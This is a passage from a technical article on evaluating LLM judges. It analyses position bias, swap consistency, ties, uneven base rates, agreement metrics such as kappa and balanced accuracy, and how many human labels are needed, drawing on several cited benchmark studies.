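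The published skews are also inconsistent with the published swap consistencies, probably because of ties. Without ties, skew can't exceed half the flip rate (1 minus swap consistency). Qwen 3 8B has a flip rate of 0.189, so its skew should be at most 0.095, but the published value is 0.192. Skew exceeds this limit for nine of the 17 judges with both figures. The two measures must treat ties differently or come from different sets of verdicts.

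If the slot share is a fraction of all verdicts, including ties, a judge that calls 20% of pairs a tie and splits the rest evenly gets a skew of 0.10 without leaning towards either slot. Skew would then be an imperfect measure of lean, and a better measure might give a stronger correlation than −0.15.

### Repeating a question and swapping its answers

Norman and colleagues also repeated each MT-Bench and JudgeBench comparison three to five times for 17 of the judges. They measured test–retest reliability with Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected score like kappa that can handle several runs. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge on MT-Bench, with an alpha of 0.992, although it had the largest skew and the highest flip rate. They call this combination the "consistency–bias paradox". It can occur because a judge that always picks slot A gives the same answer on every run.

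The next table compares three label-free measures on these 17 judges. The flip rate and the test–retest reliability come from the same benchmark as the kappa, but the skew always comes from MT-Bench.

| Measure | Correlation with kappa, MT-Bench | Correlation with kappa, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | −0.83 | −0.89 |
| Skew | −0.11 | −0.66 |
| Test–retest reliability | 0.02 | 0.37 |

The flip rate is by far the best predictor of a judge's kappa, while repeatability does not predict it on MT-Bench. Part of the link with the flip rate follows from the consistency identity, since a verdict that reverses is right in only one of the two orders. Random error in the kappas can't be the main reason for their weak correlation with skew, because the same kappas correlate at −0.83 with the flip rate. Such error could have hidden a real relation because MT-Bench separates the judges poorly,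 with all 21 kappas between 0.376 and 0.511.

### Twelve judges in seven languages

PRIMEAPE, the benchmark by Mikhailov and colleagues, covers weaker judges and more extreme skews. Five models answered each of 243 instructions in English, French, Spanish, Urdu, Hindi, Norwegian or Yoruba, which gave 2,205 usable pairs of answers. For each pair, one annotator picked the better answer or a tie for relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, and a second person reviewed the choices. Because only one person labelled each pair, the data can't show how often humans would agree with one another.

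Twelve judges made the same five choices. Mikhailov and colleagues measured each judge's agreement with humans by macro-F1. For each label, F1 combines the share of the judge's uses that are right with the share of the human uses that the judge finds. Macro-F1 averages these scores over the three labels, so a judge can't score well by always giving the most common label. Invalid outputs count as errors.

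The researchers also swapped the order of the answers and computed a position score. Each verdict counts as +1 for the first slot, −1 for the second and 0 for a tie, and the score is the average over both orders. Without ties, its absolute value is twice the skew, and its sign shows which slot the judge chose more often.

| Judge | Position score | Swap consistency (%) | Macro-F1 (%) | Valid verdicts (%) |
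|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.01 | 86.8 | 49.4 | 100.0 |
| GPT-5 | −0.07 | 83.2 | 46.8 | 99.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.01 | 68.1 | 46.5 | 95.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +0.01 | 78.0 | 45.2 | 97.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.00 | 87.4 | 44.3 | 99.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.19 | 70.9 | 41.6 | 99.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +0.24 | 55.2 | 40.7 | 97.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | +0.13 | 63.8 | 38.6 | 87.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | +0.16 | 67.0 | 34.8 | 99.3 |
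| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.48 | 31.1 | 25.8 | 73.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.30 | 43.7 | 24.2 | 74.3 |
| Phi-4-mini | +0.23 | 41.9 | 21.5 | 62.7 |

The size of the position score has a rank correlation of −0.77 with macro-F1, much stronger than on MT-Bench. This correlation depends heavily on the last three judges, whose macro-F1 is low partly because over a quarter of their verdicts were invalid. Without them, the correlation is −0.61. With only nine judges, a correlation has to reach about 0.7 in size to be significant at the 5% level.

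Even this weaker correlation comes entirely from the difference between two groups of judges. The five best have position scores no larger than 0.07, and the next four have scores between 0.13 and 0.24. Within each group, the more skewed judges tended to do slightly better. Among the top five, GPT-5 is the most skewed and has the second-highest macro-F1, while Claude Sonnet 4 has no measurable skew and the lowest macro-F1. In the next group, the two Llama models are more skewed than Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o-mini but agree with humans more.

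Swap consistency again does better, with a correlation of 0.85 for all twelve judges and 0.70 for the nine. It also detects instability that the position score does not. Qwen3-32B has a position score of −0.01, but only 68% of its verdicts stay the same when the answers are swapped. It picks the first slot in both orders in 4.9% of decisions and the second in 5.7%, so the two almost cancel in the position score. Another 21% of decisions change between a tie and a preference.

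Ties may also strengthen the correlation between balance and macro-F1. A tie adds nothing to the position score, so a judge that calls more ties gets a score closer to zero. Most judges called fewer ties than the human annotators. A judge that calls more ties could therefore look more balanced and match the human labels better, even if it is no less sensitive to order on the pairs where it picks a winner.

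The relation between lean and agreement doesn't hold across criteria. On average, the judges leaned most towards the first slot on relevance (+0.20), where their mean macro-F1 was the highest of the five criteria, at 44.8%. They leaned least on naturalness (+0.06), where their mean macro-F1 was only 33.7%. This comparison is loose because the criteria differ in how often humans call ties, but a user who relied on balance would have trusted the judges more on naturalness than on relevance.

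### Three strong judges with similar agreement

Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) used a larger sample of pairs but far fewer judges in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*. They combined three sets of human preferences into 27,734 pairs, removed questions with an objectively correct answer, and put the two responses in random order. Humans preferred the second response almost exactly half the time. Each judge had to pick one of the two responses, so there were no ties.

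| Judge | Picks the second slot (%) | Agreement with humans (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.1 | 70.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 53.1 | 70.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.2 | 68.0 |

Ranking the three judges by balance gives the same order as ranking them by agreement with humans, but this would happen by chance one time in six. The sizes of the differences are more informative. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a skew of 0.112, far larger than the other two, yet it agrees with humans only 2 to 2.5 percentage points less often than they do.

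How much of that gap is due to the judge's lean depends on how the bias works. If its threshold has shifted, its agreement on the two kinds of pair is 56.8% and 79.2%, and a neutral threshold would raise its overall agreement only to about 68.9%, still the lowest of the three. If it instead picks the second slot by default on some pairs and is unaffected by position on the rest, removing the defaults would raise its agreement to about 73%, the highest of the three. The published totals can't distinguish these cases, so they don't show whether the most skewed judge is also the worst at telling better responses from worse ones.

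The judges agreed with one another on about 82% of pairs, much more often than with humans. Their disagreement with humans therefore comes largely from shared preferences, such as a liking for concrete and measurable advice, which a slot share can't detect. In a second test, Wedgwood and colleagues compared GPT-5.1's preferences with those of Reddit users on academic and legal advice and found only about 30% agreement. Skew alone can't produce a figure that low, because it pulls agreement towards 50%, so GPT-5.1 must have mostly preferred the answers that these users rejected.

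### A judge's skew changes with the task

Choosing a judge by balance also requires that its skew on one set of pairs predicts its skew on another. *Judging the Judges*, a 2024 paper by Shi, Ma and colleagues, provides data on this from more than 100,000 verdicts by 15 judges on MT-Bench and DevBench, a benchmark of software development. (The 2026 paper that tested judges on padded and reformatted answers has the same main title.)

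Shi and colleagues separate three properties of a judge. Repetition stability is how often it gives its most frequent answer when the same prompt recurs. Position consistency is the same as swap consistency. Preference fairness is the direction and size of the lean among verdicts that change with the order. Their formula for it looks complicated but simplifies. Let F be the number of pairs on which the judge favours the first slot in both orders, and R the number on which it favours the second. The raw score weights each count by its share of the inconsistent pairs:

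R × R/(R + F) − F × F/(R + F) = R − F.

After rescaling to the range from −1 to 1, the score is (R − F)/n for n pairs. Without ties, this is twice the slot skew, and a positive value means the judge leans towards the second slot. The score's absolute value can't exceed 1 minus the position consistency. This limit necessarily produces much of the pattern that Shi and colleagues observe, in which judges become fairer as they become more consistent and the scatter plot has the shape of an arrow pointing right.

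A fair judge can still be inconsistent. On MT-Bench, GPT-4-Turbo had a fairness score of 0.02 and a consistency of 0.75, so its verdict changed on a quarter of the pairs, with hardly any net lean. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-3.5-Turbo were equally consistent, at 0.70, but their fairness scores were 0.22 and 0.06.

A judge's skew on one benchmark barely predicted its skew on the other. Claude 3 Haiku's was 0.18 on MT-Bench and 0.75 on DevBench, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's was 0.23 and 0.03. Excluding Gemini 1.5 Flash, which failed on 96% of the DevBench prompts, the rank correlation between the sizes of the two fairness scores is −0.03 across the other 14 judges. For position consistency it is 0.63. One of the two prompts allowed ties and the other didn't, which may have changed the skew, but the same difference affected consistency too.

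Newer judges also change their lean with the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 has a skew of only 0.041 in the MT-Bench data of Norman and colleagues, but with the news summaries of Zhang and colleagues, all but one of its locks were on the second slot. GPT-4o-mini changed direction. It locked on the first slot three times as often as on the second in PRIMEAPE, but ten times as often on the second as on the first with the summaries (273 pairs against 27). A user therefore has to measure skew on the pairs that the judge will compare. The JudgeBench correlation of −0.61 relates skew on one set of pairs to accuracy on another, so these changes also weaken it as evidence about lean.

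### A different parabola

*Judging the Judges* also contains a parabola centred on one half, but its axes differ from those of the curve of Zhou and colleagues. It plots position consistency against a candidate model's win rate over a fixed opponent, whereas theirs plots agreement with humans against a judge's slot share. Unlike theirs, it opens upwards, because consistency is lowest when the two models win about equally often and rises as one of them becomes clearly better. The study did not measure each judge's agreement with humans, so this curve is no evidence for or against choosing judges by balance.

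Part of the parabola follows from how Shi and colleagues define the win rate, because they count every inconsistent pair as half a win for each model. Leave out ties, let C be the position consistency, and let v be the candidate's share of the consistent verdicts. The win rate is then Cv + (1 − C)/2, and

distance of the win rate from one half = C × |v − 1/2|.

With a consistency of 0.4, the win rate must lie between 0.3 and 0.7 however different the two models are, so low consistency moves points towards the middle of the plot by definition. The underlying effect is still real, since Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 reversed far fewer verdicts when one model was much weaker than the other.

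### Capability as a confounder

A correlation across models doesn't show that removing a judge's skew would improve its agreement with humans. Models also differ in size, training and general ability. Norman and colleagues report that frontier models tend to have smaller skews than small, cheap ones. If more capable models also judge better, skew and agreement would be negatively correlated even if skew did not itself reduce agreement.

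In the shifted-threshold model, a judge's ability directly affects its skew. Suppose two judges have the same threshold shift, c = 0.5, but different sensitivities.

| Sensitivity d | Skew | Agreement | Agreement with a neutral threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 59% | 60% |
| 1.5 | 0.07 | 91% | 93% |

Both judges' thresholds have shifted by the same amount, but the more sensitive judge looks much more balanced because its evidence is usually strong enough to outweigh the lean. It agrees with humans on 32 more pairs per hundred, and almost none of that difference is due to the lean. Skew can therefore be an indirect sign of ability when comparing models. It can help identify a very weak judge, but it is a misleading guide to how much correcting the skew would improve agreement.

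A rough way to separate skew from general ability is to compare judges of similar ability. With kappa on JudgeBench as a proxy for ability, a partial rank correlation estimates how skew relates to agreement among judges with equal JudgeBench kappa. In the data of Norman and colleagues, this adjustment changes the correlation between skew and kappa from −0.50 to about +0.12 on RewardBench, and from −0.15 to about +0.23 on MT-Bench. Neither adjusted value is distinguishable from zero. For the 17 judges with a measured flip rate, the correlation between flip rate and MT-Bench kappa only weakens from −0.83 to −0.77.

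These adjustments are crude because JudgeBench kappa also measures judging. If skew caused errors on JudgeBench, holding kappa constant would remove part of the effect under study. Still, the adjustments suggest that skew predicts agreement across these models mainly because it reflects ability, while swap consistency helps predict agreement on MT-Bench beyond what JudgeBench performance predicts.

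Among models from the same company, lower skew also does not consistently predict higher kappa. Gemini 2.5 Flash has a skew of 0.125 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a skew of 0.002, but their kappas differ by only 0.010 on MT-Bench, 0.025 on JudgeBench and 0.013 on RewardBench. GPT-5.4 is more skewed than GPT-5.4-mini (0.083 against 0.013), but its kappa is higher by 0.081 on MT-Bench, 0.234 on JudgeBench and 0.081 on RewardBench.

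## When human preferences are themselves uneven

An even split is the right target for slots when answers are in random order, because the better answer then comes first about half the time. This reason doesn't apply to labels such as "accept" or "tie", to the wins of a strong system over a weak one, or to slots in a data set that stores its pairs in a fixed order. Humans choose one outcome more often than another in these cases, so a judge that divides its verdicts evenly must disagree with them on some items.

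### The ceiling for any base rate

Let π be the base rate, the share of items to which humans give a certain label, and let p be the share to which the judge gives it. If p is larger than π, the judge uses the label more often than humans do, and at least that surplus must be wrong. If p is smaller, the judge must miss at least the difference. Either way,

agreement ≤ 1 − |p − π|.

When π = 1/2, this ceiling is the same as the earlier one for slots. If humans prefer the stronger of two systems on 80% of questions, a judge that gives each system half of the wins can agree with them on at most 70%. On RewardBench in its stored order, where the right answer is always in slot A, a judge that picks each slot equally often is right exactly half of the time.

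With more than two labels, the ceiling is the sum, over all labels, of the smaller of the human share and the judge's share.

### The best judge overshoots the human share

The obvious replacement for an even split is the human share itself. The threshold model from the section on arithmetic gives a slightly different answer. Let x be the judge's evidence that an item deserves the commoner label, with mean d if humans give it that label and −d if they don't. The odds that humans give the item the commoner label are then

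[π/(1 − π)] × e^(2dx).

Agreement is highest if the judge picks the more common label whenever these odds exceed 1. This happens when x > −c, where c = ln[π/(1 − π)]/(2d). For d = 0.84 and π = 0.7, the best shift is c = 0.50. The next table compares the resulting threshold with three others for the same judge.

| Threshold | Judge picks the commoner label | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Forced to an even split | 50% | 73.6% |
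| Neutral (c = 0) | 62% | 80.0% |
| Matched to the human share | 70% | 82.3% |
| Best for agreement | 75% | 82.7% |

The best judge picks the more common label more often than humans do, because that label is the better guess on doubtful items. Making the judge pick it only as often as humans do lowers agreement with humans by just 0.4 points, so the human share is a good practical target. Forcing an even split lowers agreement by 9 points.

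A weaker judge has to favour the more common label more strongly to maximise its agreement with humans. With d = 0.25, a judge using the best threshold gives that label to 96% of items and reaches 70.4% agreement, hardly better than the 70% it would get by always giving that label. High agreement on uneven labels can therefore come almost entirely from the base rate.

### Ties and stored order

The share of pairs that humans call a tie can vary a lot within one data set. In the PRIMEAPE data of Mikhailov and colleagues, annotators called a tie on 94.6% of pairs for safety, 72.4% for truthfulness, 42.7% for relevance, 38.4% for naturalness and 13.8% for overall quality. Across languages, ties on naturalness range from 2.5% in Hindi to 95.1% in French, and ties on truthfulness from 28.0% in Yoruba to 98.8% in Spanish. Gaps this wide are probably partly due to how individual annotators use the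 tie option, since the team was small and one person labelled each pair.

No single output distribution suits all of these cases. With three verdicts, the fairness score of Zhou and colleagues would set a target of one third for each. A judge that met this target could agree with the annotators on at most 39% of the safety labels and about 80% of the overall-quality labels.

The twelve judges tested on PRIMEAPE mostly erred by calling too few ties. On safety in Yoruba, GPT-4o-mini and two 70-billion-parameter Llama models matched only 6% of the human labels because they almost always chose a winner. On 8.9% of all comparisons, the five best judges agreed on a verdict that contradicted the human label, and in 57% of those cases they preferred one answer where the annotator saw a tie. When most human labels are ties, a judge that rarely calls ties can split its wins evenly between A and B and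 still disagree with nearly all of the labels.

Plain accuracy has the opposite weakness. A baseline that always gives the most common human label reaches 66.0% accuracy without distinguishing one pair from another, and only one of the twelve judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, does better (68.8%). The baseline has an unfair advantage because it takes its label from the test data. But its macro-F1 is only 28.3, since it scores zero on the other labels humans use, and nine judges score higher.

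PRIMEAPE also shows why a user shouldn't assume that stored pairs are in balanced order. On every criterion except safety, annotators preferred answer A in 58% to 64% of the untied cases. Chance can't explain an imbalance this large across about 1,900 untied pairs on overall quality. It could come from how the benchmark orders its answers or from the annotators' bias towards the first one. If the annotators' labels are the standard, a perfect judge shown the pairs in this order would have a skew of 0.08 to 0.14, so a user who picked the judge with the most even output would pass over the perfect one. Showing each pair in both orders, as in the previous section's position test, makes an even split the right target again.

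### Judges that accept too readily

For a judge that accepts or rejects single answers, the target is the human acceptance rate, as in the experiment by Ahmad and colleagues. But a judge can come close to that rate and still miss most errors.

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models write feedback on 366 incorrect Python programs by high-school students. The same models then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models and found about 92.5% of it valid. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

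A judge with exactly these two rates would accept 94.4% of all the feedback, within 2 points of the human share, and agree with the experts on 90.7% of it. But it would miss three quarters of the invalid feedback, and a program that accepted everything would agree with the experts more often, on 92.5%. The judge's acceptance rate would be close to the human share only because the 5.6% of all the feedback that it wrongly accepts almost cancels the 3.7% that it wrongly rejects.

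These errors no longer cancel out when the share of valid feedback changes. If a weaker model wrote valid feedback only half the time, the same judge would accept 85.5% of the model's feedback and make it look far better than it is.

Combining judges helps only a little, because they tend to miss the same mistakes. A majority vote rejected only 19.2% of the invalid feedback, and more than a quarter got past all 14 judges. Jain and colleagues did better by rejecting feedback if at least four judges objected, which caught 30.9% of the invalid feedback and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. They needed human labels to choose that threshold. Their results come from a single task, so judges elsewhere may be less lenient.

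### How kappa and balanced accuracy treat uneven labels

Let h₁ be the judge's rate of agreement on items that humans accept, and h₀ its rate on items that humans reject. Plain agreement weights these two rates by how common each kind of item is. Balanced accuracy weights them equally:

balanced accuracy = (h₁ + h₀)/2.

A program that accepts everything scores 50% on this measure, and the typical judge above scores 60.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which accepted 83.8% of the valid feedback and rejected 53.5% of the invalid feedback, scores 68.7%. The order reverses under plain agreement, where the program scores 92.5%, the typical judge 90.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 81.5%.

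Kappa also corrects for the base rate, but differently. The next table shows one judge, with h₁ = 0.9 and h₀ = 0.7, on data with three base rates.

| Humans accept | Agreement | Kappa | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 0.60 | 80% |
| 90% | 88% | 0.47 | 80% |
| 95% | 89% | 0.34 | 80% |

The judge's accuracy on each kind of item is the same in all three rows. Agreement rises because most items now belong to the kind it handles better. Kappa falls because the agreement expected by chance rises faster, from 50% to 83%. A user therefore can't compare the kappas of two judges measured on data with different base rates. The same is true of macro-F1, because it depends partly on how often the judge is right when it uses a label, which falls as the label becomes rarer.

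Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend balanced accuracy for choosing a judge that will compare systems. If the true acceptance rates of two systems differ by Δ, the rates the judge reports differ by (h₁ + h₀ − 1)Δ. The factor h₁ + h₀ − 1 is Youden's J, a statistic from medical testing, and equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1. A judge with higher balanced accuracy therefore preserves more of the true difference.

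They illustrate this with two judges that look for policy violations in 1,000 answers, 83 of which are violations.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Violations found | 63 of 83 | 47 of 83 |
| Acceptable answers flagged | 133 of 917 | 69 of 917 |
| Share of answers flagged | 19.6% | 11.6% |
| Agreement | 84.7% | 89.5% |
| Kappa | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Balanced accuracy | 81% | 75% |

Judge B comes closer to the true share of 8.3% and has higher agreement and kappa (the kappas here are calculated from the published counts). Collot and colleagues call judge A better because of its higher balanced accuracy, which means that a true difference of 10 points would appear as 6.1 points with judge A and 4.9 with judge B.

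That advantage is smaller than it looks because judge A flags more answers, which makes its reported rate vary more from sample to sample. At this base rate, the ratio of J to the standard deviation of a single verdict is 1.55 for judge A and 1.53 for judge B, so a user would need nearly the same number of answers to detect a difference with either judge. Judge A is clearly better only when violations are more common. In a simulation of 100,000 choices between judges, with violation rates between 1% and 50%, choosing by balanced accuracy found the best judge 75.2% of the time, compared with 70.7% for macro-F1 and 67.5% for plain accuracy.

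The best output share also depends on the measure. In the threshold example with a base rate of 0.7, agreement peaks when the judge picks the more common label 75% of the time, kappa at about 70%, and balanced accuracy at 62%, so none of the three peaks at an even split.

### Recovering the true rate from the judge's rate

If a user knows h₁ and h₀, they can correct the judge's acceptance rate instead of trying to rebalance its verdicts. Let θ be the true acceptance rate. The judge accepts a share h₁ of the good items and a share 1 − h₀ of the bad ones, so its own rate is

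p = h₁θ + (1 − h₀)(1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + h₀ − 1)/(h₀ + h₁ − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* applies it to LLM judges. If the judge with h₁ = 0.9 and h₀ = 0.7 accepts 60% of a system's answers, the true rate is (0.6 + 0.7 − 1)/(0.7 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.3/0.6 = 50%. This judge overstates true rates below 75%, understates those above it, and is correct at exactly 75%, where its errors cancel.

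The correction makes the estimate less precise, because the user has to estimate the two rates from human labels. With 1,000 judged answers, and 100 human labels for each kind of item, the 95% interval around the 50% in the example extends about 10 points on each side. If people had instead labelled 200 randomly chosen answers from the system, those labels alone would have given an interval of 7 points on each side. Human labels alone also gave more precise estimates than the corrected judge for all seven judges the paper tested on Chatbot Arena votes.

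The correction is more useful when the labels already exist, because it stays valid if the new system has a different base rate. A simpler method adds the average difference between human and judge verdicts in the old data. If the old data had a true rate of 75%, that difference is zero, and the method leaves the 60% in the example unchanged.

The correction assumes that both error rates stay the same from one system to the next, but they may change if a new system makes subtler mistakes or comes from the judge's own model family. The correction also works badly with a weak judge. For the typical judge of Jain and colleagues, h₀ + h₁ − 1 is only 0.21, so an error of 1 point in the judge's rate becomes an error of almost 5 points in the corrected one. Jain and colleagues reduced this problem by fitting the same relation to all their models and judges at once. With human labels for five models,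 their largest error in estimating the sixth model's share of valid feedback averaged 1.2 points. The best voting rule had a largest error of 2.8 points, and the worst single judge was off by 17.6 points.

### What random order guarantees

Defenders of balance can reply that none of this affects their method. Zhou and colleagues balance the slots in pairwise comparisons. Because the order is random or the pairs are randomly drawn, an even split between slots is the right target even if one system is much better than the other. Collot and colleagues limit their argument to judges that rate one answer at a time, because pairwise comparisons produce balanced labels.

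The reply is correct if the order was randomised. In a sample of 100 pairs, chance can still put the human share of slot A anywhere between about 40% and 60%, unless the judge sees each pair in both orders. If the prompt allows ties, the even target applies only to wins for A and B, and the judge's share of ties should be compared with the human share.

Randomising the order also hides any preference for a kind of content. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) gives an extreme example. It compared 60 pairs of short stories, each with one story from a model trained to reason at length before answering (GPT-5 or DeepSeek-R1) and one from a counterpart without that training (GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3). Seven readers saw the stories in random order and chose the one they preferred. The judge, which combined several model configurations, scored each story separately,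 so it could not favour a slot. The story with the higher score won.

The judge preferred the reasoning model's story in 59 of the 60 pairs, while readers gave those stories 55.2% of their votes. For the two DeepSeek models, the judge chose the reasoning model in 19 of 20 pairs, but readers gave its stories only 42.9% of their votes. The judge had earlier passed a check against human ratings of 97 older stories, with a correlation of 0.64, but passing that check did not rule out a skew on these pairs.

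The study also reports an average agreement of 64.9% between the judge and humans. This can exceed the 56.9% ceiling given by shares of 98.3% and 55.2% because that ceiling applies to individual votes on overall preference. The 64.9% measures agreement with the majority of the seven readers, averaged over several qualities such as empathy and engagement, and counts a tied score from the judge as half an agreement. On overall preference between the DeepSeek models alone, the judge agreed with the majority on just 30.0% of pairs.

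Because the judge chose the reasoning model in all but one pair, the vote shares imply that it matched a single reader's overall preference between 53.6% and 56.9% of the time. That is low, but two readers agreed with each other on only 51.9% of their overall preferences. Agreement with individual readers would therefore not have revealed a problem with this judge. The problem is its win rate, which makes the readers' slight and divided preference look nearly unanimous.

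*LLMAdBench* found a milder case with advertisements in chatbot answers. Humans and judges compared versions of the same answer with the advertisement in one of four places. The study converted their choices into preference scores that add up to 1, so 0.25 for each place would mean no preference. When the advertisement was labeled "sponsored", humans gave the end of the answer a score of 0.364, and Claude Opus 4.6 gave it 0.846. In the fitted model, ignoring ties and order effects, humans would choose the end placement in about 63% of comparisons with the other places, and Claude in at least 94%.

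## Using balance as a check, and what to measure beside it

When answers appear in random order, a sound judge should pick each slot about half the time, and a user can test this before paying for any human labels. The test is most useful as an early step in a longer procedure:

1. Draw pairs from the material that the judge will work on. Either toss a coin for the order of each pair or show every pair in both orders.
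2. Count picks of the first slot, picks of the second slot, ties and invalid outputs separately.
3. Compute the slot share among the verdicts that name a winner, with a 95% interval.
4. Repeat the count for each kind of task.
5. Show the pairs in the opposite order too, if step 1 didn't, and compute swap consistency.
6. Have people label a random sample of the pairs without seeing the judge's verdicts.

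The judge should run at the temperature used in the real evaluation, because temperature changes how often it picks each slot. If a judge gives slot A a probability of 0.6 on every pair, it picks slot A 60% of the time at temperature 1 and every time at temperature 0. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, partly because it alters the model's behaviour.

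The counts can be computed from verdicts alone, which helps because many providers don't supply token probabilities. Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026) note in *JEV versus LLMs* that Anthropic doesn't report them and that OpenAI returns none when GPT-6 Luna reasons before answering.

Ties should be counted separately because the same judge can look mediocre or excellent depending on how they are scored. *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) compared human and LLM preferences on 150 pairs from a study of AI-generated research ideas, after combining the two presentation orders. Claude Opus 4.8 matched the human verdict exactly in 65.0% of comparisons and chose the opposite winner in 7.3%. In the other 27.7%, only one of them called a tie. Two human annotators gave exactly the same verdict only 44.0% of the time.

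The record should also distinguish an answer's position from the answer itself. *The Coin Flip Judge?* reports that response A won the majority of 50 runs on 21 of 29 questions when GPT-4o-mini was the judge, and treats this as a preference for the first position. But it also reports that the order was randomised between runs and that response A always came from GPT-4o-mini, and it acknowledges that the judge's preference for its own model's answers could explain part of the result. On 8 questions, all 50 runs produced the same outcome. If "A" meant the position and the order really varied, the judge must have ignored the content of the answers on those questions. That seems unlikely, because the most stable questions were mostly easy factual ones.

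### How precise a slot share is

Taken at face value, GPT-4o-mini's 21 of 29 is 72%, with a 95% interval from 54% to 85% (Wilson's method, which suits small samples), so its lean could be mild or very serious. For the study's other judge, GPT-4.1-mini, 17 of 29 gives an interval from 41% to 74%. Only GPT-4o-mini's lean differs significantly from an even split, but the data don't show that it leans more than GPT-4.1-mini.

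With 2,400 independent comparisons, the interval around an even split would extend about 2 percentage points on each side. With about 385, it would extend 5 points on each side, which is precise enough to detect a seriously harmful skew.

Comparisons that share a source text are worth less, because a judge may lean one way on one article and the other way on the next. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the standard correction, which divides the number of comparisons by the design effect,

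1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of comparisons per source and ρ is their correlation within a source. ZEPO's 2,400 comparisons on SummEval come from 10 articles, so m is 240. If ρ were only 0.01, the interval would widen to 3.7 points on each side. If ρ were 0.1, the 2,400 comparisons would be worth about 96 independent ones, and the interval would extend 10 points on each side. Such losses are realistic. On a reading test where many questions share a passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one.

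Showing each pair in both orders gives a more precise estimate of the slot share, because only pairs where the judge picks the same slot both times can move the share away from 0.5. Suppose the judge picks the first slot both times in 15% of 1,200 independent pairs and the second slot both times in 5%. The slot share is then 0.55, plus or minus 1.2 points, compared with plus or minus 2 points for 2,400 separate pairs shown once each in random order.

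A user can also test whether a judge favors one slot by counting how often it chooses each slot in both orders. In Zhang and colleagues' data, DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose the second slot both times for 68 pairs and the first slot both times for 38, a split that would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. For another 36 pairs, its verdict changed with the order but it didn't choose the same slot both times, so these counts alone would miss a quarter of the order effects.

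A skew can be statistically significant and still barely reduce agreement with humans. In Wedgwood and colleagues' data, GPT-5.1 picked the second slot 53.1% of the time. Because the sample had more than 27,000 pairs, the p-value was about 4 × 10⁻²⁰. But in the shifted-threshold model, a skew of this size lowers agreement by less than 0.1 points. The size of the skew and its interval are therefore more useful than a significance test.

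Breaking the result down by task can reveal leans that cancel in the total. A judge with a slot share of 0.65 on coding and 0.35 on creative writing has an overall share of 0.50 if the two sets are equally large. But checking many tasks separately can produce false alarms. If a judge has no lean on any of ten tasks, there is still about a 40% chance that at least one interval excludes an even split.

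The same breakdown by task category is useful for stability. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, GPT-4o-mini's verdict differed from its own majority verdict in 39% of coding runs and 11% of reasoning runs. For GPT-4.1-mini, the figures were 22% and 32%. Each figure comes from only three questions, which is enough to suggest where to collect more data but not which judge to use.

### What human labels add

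With 100 randomly chosen human labels, a measured agreement of 70% has a margin of error of about 9 points, and with 400 labels the margin is 4.5 points. A hundred labels are therefore enough to distinguish a useful judge from a coin flip, but not to rank two good prompts. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) points out that studies don't usually justify the size of their validation samples.

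Running the judge in both orders reduces the number of human labels needed to estimate its agreement in a single order. Ties aside, a judge that picks the same position in both orders (a locked pair) is right in one order and wrong in the other. The pair counts as half right whatever the human label is, so only consistent pairs need labels. For a judge with a swap consistency of 0.7 and an agreement of 0.8 on consistent pairs, 100 labels on consistent pairs estimate the overall agreement of 0.71 to within 5.5 points, compared with 8.9 points for 100 labels on random pairs.

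When a user compares two judge prompts, only the pairs on which the prompts give different verdicts can affect which prompt agrees better with humans. If the verdicts differ on 20% of 300 pairs, labelling those 60 is enough to measure the difference in agreement to within about 5 points, as precisely as labelling all 300.

A judge's agreement with human labels also needs to be compared with a human rater's agreement with them. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) groups items by how much human raters agreed on them, and compares the judge with a human rater whose rating is excluded from the pooled label. On three software engineering benchmarks, the best judges from the original studies scored below this human baseline overall.

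Leaving out disputed items makes a judge look better than it would on the full set. Denney and DiGiuseppe scored models only on tweets that two trained annotators had labelled the same way. This excluded 69 of the 480 tweets in the 2023 sample, so GPT-6 Luna's 84.2% accuracy applies only to the clearer cases.

Users should also test a judge on different labels from those they used to improve its prompt. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, observes that tools for building judges rarely keep the two sets separate. Arawjo also warns against running significance tests on raw judge scores, even when agreement with humans is high. In simulations, for many measures of agreement on numeric scores, false positives were most common when agreement was almost perfect. A likely reason is that when a judge has little random error but slightly favors one system,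 its preference looks like a reliable difference between the systems.

Arawjo's remedy is prediction-powered inference, which estimates the judge's average error from the labelled items and removes it from the result for all items. The accompanying software does not report statistics when there are fewer than 15 human labels. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives an example of a judge that accepts or rejects answers, where an interval less than 10 points wide requires about 200 labels, even with unlimited judge verdicts.

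### What each result justifies

The next table assumes random or balanced order and no ties.

| Result | What follows | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Slot share clearly away from one half | Order decides some verdicts, and agreement can't exceed 1 minus the skew | How good the judge would be without the lean |
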